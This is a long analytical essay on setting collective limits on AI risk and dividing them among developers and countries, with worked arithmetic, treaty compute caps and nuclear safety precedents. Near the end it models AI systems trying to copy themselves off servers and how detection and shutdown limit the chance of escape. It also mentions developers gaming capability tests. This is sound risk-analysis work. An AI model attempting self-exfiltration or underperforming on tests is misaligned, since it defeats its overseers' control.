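# Deriving company and national duties from a limit on AI risk: top-down and bottom-up methods

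## Two ways to set duties under a limit on AI risk

A limit on AI risk states how much harm from artificial intelligence a society, or a group of states, is willing to accept. A company cannot work out its own obligations from the limit alone, because developers in several countries build the most capable models, under different governments and internal rules, and any of them could cause serious harm. Someone therefore has to translate the limit into duties for particular companies and countries. Regulators and diplomats have done comparable work on greenhouse gases, nuclear plants and aircraft, using two methods. In the top-down method, they first set a collective limit, which is the total risk from all parties that must not be exceeded, and then derive each party's duty from it. In the bottom-up method, each party pledges what it judges feasible, and someone then compares the sum of the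 pledges with the goal.

Both methods address the problem that total risk can exceed what society would accept even if every developer keeps its promises. Developers acknowledge this problem in their safety frameworks, the published policies that link their models' abilities to safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives it as the reason for a major rewrite in February 2026, since total catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do and Anthropic controls only its own actions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, earlier versions committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from a more ambitious set of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow alone. Anthropic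 argues that if one careful developer stopped while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The premise of that argument is hard to dispute, although Anthropic has commercial reasons to like the argument and concedes that the situation has not yet arisen. Google likewise writes in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its measures would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". People with less at stake agree. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts answer over several rounds, with 272 participants. For most risks, they placed primary responsibility on general-purpose AI developers together with governments, regulators and standards bodies. The paper treats voluntary action by developers as insufficient, because a developer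 that slows down bears all the losses but shares the benefit with everyone.

Another problem, besides competition, is that many developers now judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline, which is often the models already available. Suppose each company may release any model that adds no more than 1 billion dollars a year to the expected damage from existing models. After ten compliant releases, expected damage could be up by 10 billion dollars a year. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that total risk can rise gradually in this way without showing up in any single assessment.

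### One limit, worked from both ends

An invented case shows how the methods differ. Companies A, B and C sell models that criminals can use for cyberattacks, and a government decides to accept at most 12 billion dollars a year in extra damage from the three companies' models combined. For simplicity, the total is the sum of the extra damage from each company's models.

Working top-down, the government divides the 12 billion. It might give each company an equal share (the part of the collective limit allotted to one party) of 4 billion. An engineer still cannot do much with that figure, so the next thing anyone needs is a risk model: a step-by-step account of how a model's capability leads to harm, with a probability or quantity at each step. A very short one multiplies the number of attempts by the chance of success and the harm per success. The product is the expected harm, which Anterola,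 Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, take as the basic quantity for risks of misuse. Say that company A's model would lead criminals to attempt 40,000 attacks a year that they would not otherwise attempt, and that each success costs its victims 1 million dollars. Then A's share allows a success rate of 10%:

40,000 attempts × 0.10 × 1 million dollars = 4 billion dollars

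This gives A a duty it can act on. Before attackers using its model could succeed more than one time in ten, A must either add safeguards that keep the success rate from exceeding that level or withhold the model.

In the bottom-up method, the government starts by asking each company for a pledge. A pledge is a duty that a party chooses for itself, usually without legal force. A pledges to keep the extra damage from its models to 3 billion dollars, B to 5 billion and C to 7 billion. These pledges add up to 15 billion, which is 3 billion over the limit, so the government asks for lower figures. B comes down to 4.5 billion and C to 6 billion, while A replies that it has already offered the most. The total is now 13.5 billion, so the country will still exceed its limit of 12 billion even if every company keeps its pledge.

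A set of duties is adequate if keeping them would hold total risk within the collective limit, and feasible if the parties will accept and keep them. The equal shares are adequate, since they add to 12 billion, but C wanted 7 billion and received 4 billion. If C moves abroad or ignores the rule and carries on as planned, while A and B use their full shares, the total is 4 + 4 + 7 = 15 billion. With these numbers, an adequate division that one company rejects does no better than the pledges did before any bargaining. The pledges are more feasible, because the companies wrote them and will probably keep them, but they are too loose to meet the limit.

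Regulators outside AI also use top-down arithmetic, sometimes on a small scale. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the American rules for rocket launches, which once set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of the three main dangers (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). Regulators replaced these with a single combined limit of 100 in a million. The permitted total rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but operators gained more freedom to decide how to divide it among the dangers. For example, a launch with a debris risk of 50 in a million and a risk of 20 in a million from each of the other two dangers fails the old rule but passes the new one.

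Work of this kind on AI seems to be mostly confined to research so far. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that must stay under a fixed risk ceiling at all times until its project is complete. In the simulations, development slows as much as the ceiling requires. The paper compares this with rules that prescribe an action, such as reserving a minimum share of computing power for safety work. A developer can fully comply with such a rule and still end up with more risk than anyone wanted, because the rule doesn't specify a level of risk.

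### Kyoto and Paris

The labels "top-down" and "bottom-up" are familiar from climate diplomacy. In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, the first legally binding climate treaty, governments negotiated emissions targets that industrialised countries had to meet. The treaty is a loose example of the top-down method, since governments bargained over the targets instead of calculating them from a tolerable amount of warming.

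The Paris Agreement of 2015 sets a shared goal of holding warming well below 2°C and pursuing efforts to stay within 1.5°C, and each country chooses its own contribution. The more than 190 parties must submit increasingly strong contributions, but as Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* points out, they have no legal duty to achieve them, only a political expectation that they will, backed by the risk to their reputations if they don't.

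Comparing AI with climate is useful up to a point. Harvard International Review doubts that China and the United States are as willing to restrain themselves on AI as on climate. A more basic difference is that AI developers have no agreed unit of risk, and most of them do not state their pledges in units of risk at all. By contrast, a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet by the same amount whoever emits it, so anyone can add up climate pledges once governments have expressed them in tonnes.

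### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold is a level of risk, stated as likelihood and severity of harm, above which an activity is unacceptable. In American aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. A capability threshold is a description of an AI model's ability that, if met, triggers stronger safeguards or a halt. For example, Anthropic's policy includes the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as science undergraduates, make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The description doesn't include a probability or an estimate of how many people would try.

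Developers have a fair reason for working this way, because they can test what a model can do much more reliably than they can estimate the harm that will follow. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model. They add that regulators have the most legitimacy to decide how much risk is too much. In practice, the link between capability thresholds and risk is often weak. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use capabilities as a proxy for risk and often neglect outside factors, such as how many attackers there are and what kind.

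In the invented case, if the number of extra attacks rises from 40,000 to 80,000 a year, the expected harm doubles to 8 billion dollars, even though company A's model has not changed and is still at its 10% threshold. To stay within its share, A would now need a threshold of 5%. A capability threshold depends on assumptions about the world, which can go out of date even when the model stays the same.

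A risk threshold is not necessarily a collective limit. The aviation figure, for example, is a rate per flight hour, so if airlines fly twice as many hours, the expected number of catastrophic failures doubles even though every aircraft still complies.

### Who sets the duties at the end of 2026

AI companies mostly set their own risk thresholds. They began to publish safety frameworks voluntarily in September 2023, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have done so. Many of these policies stem from the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary accord that sixteen companies accepted at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more have since joined. Each signatory agrees to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, and it chooses the thresholds itself. Companies therefore make pledges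 as the bottom-up method describes, but there is little sign yet of anyone adding the pledges up.

Governments have started to put some of this into law. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on developers of the largest general-purpose models. The EU's code of practice for these models requires developers to apply thresholds with a safety margin, though Ziosi and colleagues note that developers may express their risk estimates in words like "moderate" or "critical" as well as in numbers. In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of contributing materially to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures define how large a disaster must be for the laws to apply, but not how probable such a disaster may be, either for one developer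 or for all of them.

Congress has not passed a comprehensive AI law, and *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that states are regulating AI themselves. Both parties support bills that would require frontier developers to follow a risk-based framework, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government. The sponsors of one leading bill, the FRONTIER Act, are rewriting it so that it would not override stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

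As far as the published record shows, no government has adopted a numerical collective limit on AI risk, though the evidence for this is indirect. Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the field stage by stage and found that criteria for accepting the combined risks of even a single company's model are often absent or implicit. They contrast this with aviation, where the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than individual companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

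### The order of the work

A government that works top-down must first choose a limit, measured in deaths, dollars or the probability of a defined disaster over a stated period. Next it must establish how the risks from several developers combine. The invented case simply added them, which can be badly misleading. If criminals can carry out the same attack with A's model or B's, restraint by A alone may prevent very little, because they will switch to B's. Only then can the government divide the limit, equally or by some other rule, and use a risk model to turn each share into capability thresholds. An error at one step carries into the later ones, so a wrong assumption about how the risks combine will make every share wrong, however fair the division.

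The bottom-up method is to collect pledges, add them up, compare the total with the goal and ask for more if it falls short, repeating this for as many rounds as the parties will accept. Pledges are hard to add when they measure different things. Anterola and colleagues compared one OpenAI threshold for cyberattacks, which describes what a model can do, with a Google DeepMind threshold that refers to additional expected harm, and concluded that the same model could reach the first without triggering the second. Adding pledges like these requires running a risk model in the other direction, from capability to expected harm. The bottom-up method therefore still requires choosing a limit and modelling risk, but later. This lets the parties begin sooner, though for a while they can't tell whether they have promised enough.

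The two methods can also be combined. Anterola and colleagues propose a floor, a minimum requirement that applies equally to all developers and leaves each free to do more, together with a shared way of measuring compliance. This would remove some of the pressure to match the laxest competitor, at least once someone can enforce it, but it would not cap the total expected damage. If the floor in the invented case lets each developer cause up to 4 billion dollars in expected damage, three developers can together reach the limit of 12 billion, and a fourth can enter the market, meet the same requirement, and raise the total to 16 billion.

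## Choosing the limit and the unit it is stated in

To set a collective limit, a government has to decide how much risk to accept and what unit to state it in. The invented case used dollars of extra damage a year, largely because dollars are easy to add. People who propose limits on AI use other units too. The choice of unit matters as much as the number, because it determines what people can measure, divide among developers and check.

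### Four possible units

The main options are to limit the probability of a defined catastrophe per year, expected harm, training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), or the rate of AI progress (how quickly the abilities of the best models grow).

| Unit | Can anyone measure it? | Can a government divide it? | Can outsiders verify it? | How closely does it track risk? |
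|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of a defined catastrophe per year | Only through models and expert judgement | Roughly, if the developers' risks are small and separate | Only by examining the reasoning | Directly, for the catastrophe in question |
| Expected harm per year | Partly, where past losses provide data | Yes, where harms add up | Partly, for frequent harms | Directly, but an average hides rare disasters |
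| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Well for large data centres, badly for small ones | Loosely, and less well each year |
| Rate of progress | Imperfectly, through tests of ability | No, though everyone can face the same limit | Badly for unreleased models | Indirectly, through the time left to prepare |

A limit on probability might allow a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 1,000 people. If ten developers' risks are separate, each could be allowed a chance of about 1 in 100,000 a year. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 12-month period suits the business calendar but could leave out harm from biological weapons, which can take several years to develop. Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether to count indirect effects, such as harm to workers who lose their jobs to AI.

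Experience can't confirm a very small probability. If the true chance of such an attack were 1 in 100 a year, a hundred times the limit, a decade would still pass without one about 90% of the time.

With expected harm, a company can compare different dangers in one unit. If it states its risks from cyberattacks and biological weapons in expected deaths, it can see where more safety work would save the most lives. But a certain loss of 1 billion dollars a year has the same expected harm as a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing 1 trillion dollars, and few governments would consider the two equally bad. This is probably why regulators who limit deaths tend to set a maximum likelihood for each of several levels of severity, instead of one limit on the average.

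Where AI adds to an existing danger, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk and state it in absolute terms. They note that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

### The American nuclear safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses the country's reactors, has worked from an acceptable public risk towards figures engineers can use. In June 1986 it approved a policy statement that began with the qualitative principle that nuclear plants should impose "no significant additional risk to life and health" on individuals (Los Angeles Times, *The Nation*, 1986).

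The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then expressed the principle as two quantitative objectives, which it uses to judge whether a plant meets the goals. For an average person living near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. For the population in the area, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1% of the cancer risk from all other causes.

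An engineer cannot test a pump against a cancer rate, so the nuclear industry also uses core-damage frequency, which is how often a reactor is likely to have an accident that damages its core. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, give the American figures as less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage and less than 1 in a million for a large release of radioactivity.

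Some round numbers, assumed for illustration, show how these figures fit together. Suppose an American's yearly risk of dying in an accident is 5 in 10,000, and of dying from cancer 2 in 1,000. The two goals then become:

Prompt death: 0.001 × 5 in 10,000 = 5 in 10 million a year

Cancer: 0.001 × 2 in 1,000 = 2 in a million a year

A neighbour's risk is the core-damage frequency multiplied by the chance that core damage kills that neighbour. With one core-damage accident every 10,000 years, the plant meets the cancer goal only if that chance is 2% or less:

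1 in 10,000 × 0.02 = 2 in a million a year

By the same arithmetic, the chance of prompt death after core damage must be 0.5% or less. So the core-damage figure protects the public only if the containment building and evacuation plans work well, which is presumably why there is a separate figure for large releases.

Now take a fleet of 100 reactors, each exactly at the core-damage figure:

100 × 1 in 10,000 = 0.01 core-damage accidents a year

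The reactor fleet's accident rate is one per century on average, which gives about a one in three chance of at least one accident in 40 years. Its rate of large releases is 1 in 10,000 a year. Doubling the number of reactors doubles both rates, just as doubling flight hours doubles the expected number of accidents in aviation.

The commission can accept this because its goals protect the people near each plant. Koessler and colleagues report that the individual goal covers people within 1 mile and the population goal covers people within 50 miles. A new reactor in another state adds almost nothing to these people's risk, so the commission could give every reactor the same figure without dividing up a national total. Different AI companies can endanger the same people, since a criminal can attack the same hospital with any company's model. Koessler and colleagues also think that a limit on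 AI may have to count harm anywhere in the world. Anyone who applies the nuclear method to AI would need to add a limit on the total risk from all companies, which neither numerical goal provides.

The goals are also less binding than Behrens and Özcan suggest when they describe the American figures as requirements. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission says its policy statement "was not a regulation", although it influenced the guidelines for deciding when existing plants need upgrades. In 2000 the commission was still discussing whether to make preventing core damage a safety goal in its own right, two years after an advisory committee recommended doing so with the figure of 1 in 10,000. The commission also acknowledges that the goals leave out some harms, including damage to the environment and risks to workers.

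The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, called plant owners' risk calculations overly optimistic because they covered only damage to the reactor core and not the used fuel in storage pools. It also complained that the commission required owners to calculate accident probabilities without setting minimum standards for the calculation. A regulator that sets a limit without such standards gives companies considerable freedom to judge their own compliance.

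### Proposals that state a level of risk for AI

Koessler and colleagues favor stating limits on AI in terms of risk because a limit on compute or capability can catch harmless models and miss dangerous ones, whereas a limit on risk refers to the harm itself. They add that a company that commits to a limit in advance finds it harder to decide, after seeing a risk estimate, that the risk is acceptable, and that the company remains free to find the cheapest safeguards that work.

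They offer a framework for choosing a limit but don't propose one, and their survey of other industries shows that borrowing one would be hard. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable frequency ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Regulators could compare costs and benefits instead. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should accompany each death, using aviation as their model and company revenue as the measure of benefit. For AI, revenue would leave out much of what people hope to gain, such as scientific discoveries.

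Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, start from the harms society should refuse to tolerate, in eight categories that include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, deception, discrimination and socioeconomic disruption. Their first draft dealt only with malicious use. They widened it after workshops with companies, academics and officials, partly because they came to think the gradual effects of AI in critical areas of life were the more likely danger. They advise developers and governments to leave a margin of safety for errors in the estimates, to judge any increase in risk against a suitable base case, and to settle for "good, not perfect" thresholds while data are scarce.

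The wide scope makes it harder to set a single limit. Nobody can add discrimination to deaths without a rate for converting one into the other, and whoever chose the rate would have to defend it. A government could set a separate limit for each kind of harm, but it would then have to divide several limits instead of one.

Others, including the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, would put a ceiling on the probability of human extinction. Suppose the ceiling were 1 in a million a year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that many experts see around a 10% chance of AI advances causing human extinction. Spread evenly over 25 years, that is about 0.4% a year, or some 4,000 times the ceiling. A government that accepted both numbers would have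 to stop the most advanced development until someone produced much better evidence of safety. Scher and colleagues want a halt of this kind but would enforce it with a limit on compute.

### Compute caps in treaty proposals

People who draft treaties often state the limit in compute because training an advanced model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare eight proposals for international agreements, four of which specify a cap. Scher and colleagues would ban training runs above 10^24 operations (a 1 followed by 24 zeros). Al Ramiah and colleagues would set the cap at 10^25, and proposals by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues set it at 10^27.

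The highest cap is a thousand times the lowest. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The lowest cap would ban any new run of that size, while the highest would allow one 250 times larger. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous abilities, and they chose a low cap because they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They would also require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22 operations.

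Compute is only loosely related to risk, and the relationship weakens over time. Better algorithms and data let developers build a more capable model with the same number of operations. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. A model that takes 10^25 operations today would take about 1.25 × 10^24 in three years, so a fixed cap would allow increasingly dangerous models. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that progress would continue even under a cap below the amounts developers commonly use now. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict some research into algorithms, which inspectors would find much harder to observe than chips. For reasons like these, Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out the models that need a closer look.

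Lower caps are also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres with about 10,000 H100s (a common AI chip made by Nvidia) or the equivalent, but may miss smaller ones. A hundred such chips fit in a 12-metre container. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a facility with 1,000 of them would reach the lowest cap in about 29 days:

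1,000 chips × 4 × 10^14 operations a second × 2.5 million seconds = 10^24 operations

The same facility would need about 80 years to reach 10^27. So the most cautious cap is also the easiest to break without being detected. This may overstate the problem, since the detection estimate comes from a single open analysis and intelligence agencies may be better at detection. Scher and colleagues would also require any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility, although inspectors would still have to find hidden clusters.

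Operations are at least easy to add, so a government could divide a total among companies or let them trade compute permits. The treaty caps, however, limit the size of a single training run, so a company could carry out fifty runs just below the cap without breaking it. Like the core-damage figure, these caps don't fix a total.

### Limiting the rate of progress

Finke reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they would prefer a slower pace of AI development, though they doubted whether an international agreement was feasible.

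A limit on the rate might allow the length of task the best models can complete to double at most once a year. If that length would otherwise double every four months, an eightfold increase would take three years instead of one. Society would have two more years to improve its defences, but would eventually face the same models. A limit on the rate therefore keeps risk down only if people use the extra time well.

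A government can't divide a limit on the rate of AI improvement among companies the way it can divide a limit on total damage. If three equally advanced companies each improve at the permitted rate, the best model in the world also improves at that rate, not three times as fast. If every company had the same limit, a company that started behind could never catch up, so it would have good reason to refuse. The government could instead restrict only the leaders, which would let the others close the gap.

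Measurement is also a problem. Once a test score has legal consequences, developers have a reason to keep it low without making the model less capable, and outsiders can't test a model they don't know exists.

### Who may set the limit

Behrens and Özcan find that in the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies have to show that they meet it. AI companies mostly do both themselves.

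Few specialists seem happy with that. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues at the OECD, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Oxford invited 379 experts from government, business, academia and civil society to rate 98 statements. The 166 who took part in September and October 2024 used a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). The researchers also ran an open consultation, which drew 45 people.

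Respondents gave their lowest score (−1.43) to the statement that companies alone should set thresholds. They rated governments alone higher (−0.42), but preferred panels that bring together governments, companies, academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). They were neutral (−0.03) about letting governments set the outer bounds while companies set individual thresholds within them. The top-down method needs a similar division of labour, so this neutral response is awkward for it.

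Among statements about how thresholds work, respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify them (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). Most respondents wanted a level above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and different levels for different harms (1.22). Support was weaker for expressing thresholds as numbers or numerical ranges (0.62), and about a third neither agreed nor disagreed. Respondents had no clear view on whether to have compute thresholds at all (0.28).

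Private-sector respondents were slightly against Koessler and colleagues' idea of basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while other respondents were in favour (0.70).

The survey had no question about whether thresholds are a good tool, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the questions may have made thresholds seem desirable. The scores are better evidence of which thresholds these experts prefer than of how much they want thresholds.

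There is a good argument for keeping companies out of the final decision on the limit. They know most about their models, so they should help estimate the risk, but accepting a risk means deciding on behalf of the people it might harm. A company collects the revenue from a release, while outsiders bear most of the danger. At the AI Action Summit in Paris, experts from industry, government and civil society agreed that thresholds involve many value judgements, and an OECD summary of the discussion adds that precise probabilities can conceal those judgements.

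The nuclear goals show how a public body can make such a judgement more openly. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2001) records two public workshops in 1981, a round of public comments and four public meetings in 1982, and then a two-year evaluation. Many commenters from the industry wanted 1% instead of 0.1%, which would have let plants impose ten times the risk, and no engineering calculation could have settled that argument. Some participants in the survey doubted that the public knows enough to contribute. That seems a better reason for not asking the public how likely an accident is than for not asking how much risk it will accept.

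A national regulator has a weaker claim to set the limit when the harm crosses borders. Scher and colleagues propose an international agreement run by the United States and China through an executive council, which other powerful states might later join. They reason that these two countries lead AI development and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They are probably right that this makes a deal more feasible, but people in most other countries would live under a limit their governments had no part in setting.

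### Whether the estimates can support a number

One objection to a numerical limit is that nobody can estimate AI risk well enough to apply it. Koessler and colleagues acknowledge that estimation is difficult because there are few past incidents to learn from, researchers don't understand well why AI systems fail, and the relevant knowledge is split between companies and governments. Companies know what their models can do, while governments know more about potential attackers. Raman and colleagues warn that estimates of rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line.

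A wide range of expert estimates matters less when the whole range lies on one side of the limit. If the limit is a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, experts whose estimates run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 disagree about whether the risk exceeds it. If their estimates run from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, they still disagree about the size of the risk, but all of them put it above the limit.

Some participants at the Paris summit replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it. This comparison is only partly convincing, because engineers can record how often pumps and valves fail, but there is no comparable record for terrorists with access to an advanced AI model. A better reply, which Koessler and colleagues also make, is that companies already accept some level of risk whenever they release a model. Without a stated limit, they make the same judgement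 with less scrutiny.

A binding number also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and the experts in the survey strongly expected them to play down risks (1.44). Koessler and colleagues suggest giving different parts of the estimate to different assessors, so that no single assessor could easily steer the total. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate how much a model helps with the idea, and others how much it helps with acquiring, growing, formulating and releasing the agent.

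These points count heavily against an automatic rule that bans a model whenever its estimated risk exceeds the limit. The survey respondents were evenly balanced on such a rule (0.00), but agreed much more readily that a company should examine the model further before releasing it (1.49). Koessler and colleagues would let an estimate above the limit trigger extra tests or a report to the board or regulator, who might have the power to veto the release. A limit used this way is still useful, but a regulator who can waive it case by case cannot be sure that total risk will stay within it.

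### Whether a round number becomes a false cliff

People may also start to treat a limit as the exact point where safety ends. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a climate advocate, describes this happening with the 1.5°C target. The target focused attention and gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as a single point of no return. The science pointed to many thresholds at different temperatures, some of which would play out over thousands of years. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that the fight wasn't lost and that every fraction of a degree still mattered. The advocate sees a similar fixation in debates about when AI will reach human-level general intelligence.

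Regulators in other industries partly address this problem by using two thresholds. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant as unacceptable and below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. An operator between the two, at 1 in 20,000 for example, must keep reducing risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. The survey respondents supported the same arrangement for AI (0.90).

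Critics call this approach vague because people can keep arguing about what counts as grossly disproportionate. It also complicates the top-down method, since a government can't easily divide a range among companies. The government could divide the upper threshold instead and require every company to reduce its risk further where it can afford to. It should also say beforehand what happens if the total risk exceeds the threshold, so that nobody can treat the first breach as a reason to give up. Researchers have run experiments on a separate question, whether people cooperate less when they are unsure where the danger begins.

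### When to relax a limit

Countries that agree to a limit will want to know how it ends. Finke examines this for a compute cap signed by the NATO countries and China, assuming that other countries might still develop advanced AI and that signatories comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the arms-control and environmental treaties Finke reviews specifies what would show that the treaty had achieved its purpose and could end. Most concentrate on how a dissatisfied country may leave.

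Finke grades seven possible conditions for raising the cap. A condition is accurate if meeting it shows that the risks have fallen, and verifiable if the parties can tell when someone has met it. It preserves sovereignty if countries keep enough freedom to change their minds, and it has precedent if earlier treaties used it successfully.

| Condition for raising the cap | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
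|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the cap is permanent) | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed date | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Better preparation for the risks | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

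The medium grade for an absence of incidents seems generous. As Finke notes, a country that wanted to keep the cap could arrange some incidents, and a quiet period under the cap is weak evidence of what would happen without it. Better preparation is the only condition with high accuracy, which Finke considers the most important quality, but experts do not agree on how to measure it. They might ask for a capable model that withstands determined attempts to misuse it, or one whose outputs they can fully explain.

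Finke therefore recommends a cap that lasts five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. The conditions would cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the parties can't agree on the conditions by the deadline, they may extend the cap by two years or end it. A country could withdraw after extraordinary events by giving four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of an advanced AI data centre has taken so far.

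The deadline pressures everyone to agree, but it also helps any country that wants the cap to expire, since that country can reject every proposal and then refuse an extension. A rule that the cap continues until the parties agree would be safer, though fewer countries might sign it.

Countries can also adopt a compute cap without agreeing how dangerous AI is, but they have no sound basis for raising it until they can estimate the risk. Finke thinks limits on particular abilities, such as an AI's ability to copy itself without human help, might not need conditions for relaxing them because they address the danger more directly. But nobody has yet defined those abilities in a way that developers couldn't get around.

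## How the risks of several developers combine

A government can divide a limit only if it knows how the parts combine into the total. Carbon dioxide emissions add up, so if one country emits 10 million tonnes less and the others' emissions stay the same, the world total falls by 10 million tonnes. With AI, how much one developer adds to the total risk often depends on what the other developers are doing.

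*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) defines a risk tolerance as the aggregate risk that society will accept from AI systems, but has each developer set its own and stay under it because there is no regulator to set one. If five developers each treat a tolerance of 1% a year as their own allowance, the total risk can be almost 5% a year.

### Independent accidents

Suppose that n developers each have a chance p of causing a catastrophe in a given year, and that an accident at one company makes an accident at another neither more nor less likely. Each developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, so all of them do with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

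1 − (1 − p)^n

If five developers each carry an independent 1% annual risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9% a year. Over ten years it is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. To hold the total at 1% a year, each developer must stay near 0.2%, a fifth of the limit. Dividing the limit equally works here because two catastrophes in the same year would be very rare, so adding the chances hardly overcounts. Addition works badly for large risks. Five risks of 30% add up to 150%, while the formula gives 83%.

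Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, discuss the same formula for the many AI systems that a single developer runs, and call it naive. One reason is that developers react to failed attempts. Say that AI systems try to copy themselves off a company's servers, and that each attempt has a 10% chance of succeeding, a 30% chance of alerting the company and a 60% chance of doing neither. By the formula, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds with a probability of 88%. But if the company switches off all its systems the first time it catches one, the chance that a success comes first is only:

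0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.30) = 25%

Even this is approximate, because a system that fails without being caught may learn something useful for its next attempt. Several developers would get the same protection only if each heard about the others' near misses and acted on them. Rules on reporting near misses could therefore reduce the total risk without changing anyone's share.

Harms from everyday accidents add up across companies, much as carbon dioxide emissions do. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, expect harms such as bad health advice or help with a suicide attempt to grow with the number of people who use a risky model. If company A has 50 million users and its model seriously harms one in a million of them each year, it harms 50 people a year. Halving the rate spares 25 of them, whatever companies B and C do. Ordinary users aren't looking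 for the most dangerous model, so they have no reason to leave A because it has become safer. A government can therefore divide a limit on this kind of harm much as it would divide an emissions budget.

### Failures with a common cause

AI developers train their models in similar ways, so a flaw in one company's method may be present in all of them. If the failures of five developers are perfectly correlated, either all five fail or none does, and the chance of a catastrophe stays at 1% a year. Clymer and colleagues give a rule that covers both this case and the independent one:

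P(A or B) = 1 − [1 − P(A, given that B does not fail)] × [1 − P(B)]

If two developers each have a 1% chance of failure and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 1.99%. If their failures are perfectly correlated, neither fails without the other, so the chance is 1%. The true figure for two developers is probably between these. For five developers at 1% each, if half of each developer's risk comes from a flaw they all share and the rest is independent, the combined risk is about 3%.

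Perfect correlation gives the lower figure, but the average number of failures is still 0.05 a year, the same as when developers fail independently. If each failure costs 100 billion dollars, the expected harm is 5 billion dollars a year either way, but perfectly correlated failures cause a single loss of 500 billion. Correlation therefore makes a limit on the probability of catastrophe easier to meet but does not affect whether a limit on expected harm is met. Five simultaneous failures could also do more than five times the damage of one, because nobody would have a working system to fall back on.

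A government that doesn't know how strongly the failures are correlated can still safely divide a limit on probability among developers. The chance of at least one failure can never exceed the sum of the separate chances, so limiting each of five developers to 0.2% keeps the total at or below 1%. However, these limits may be up to five times stricter than necessary.

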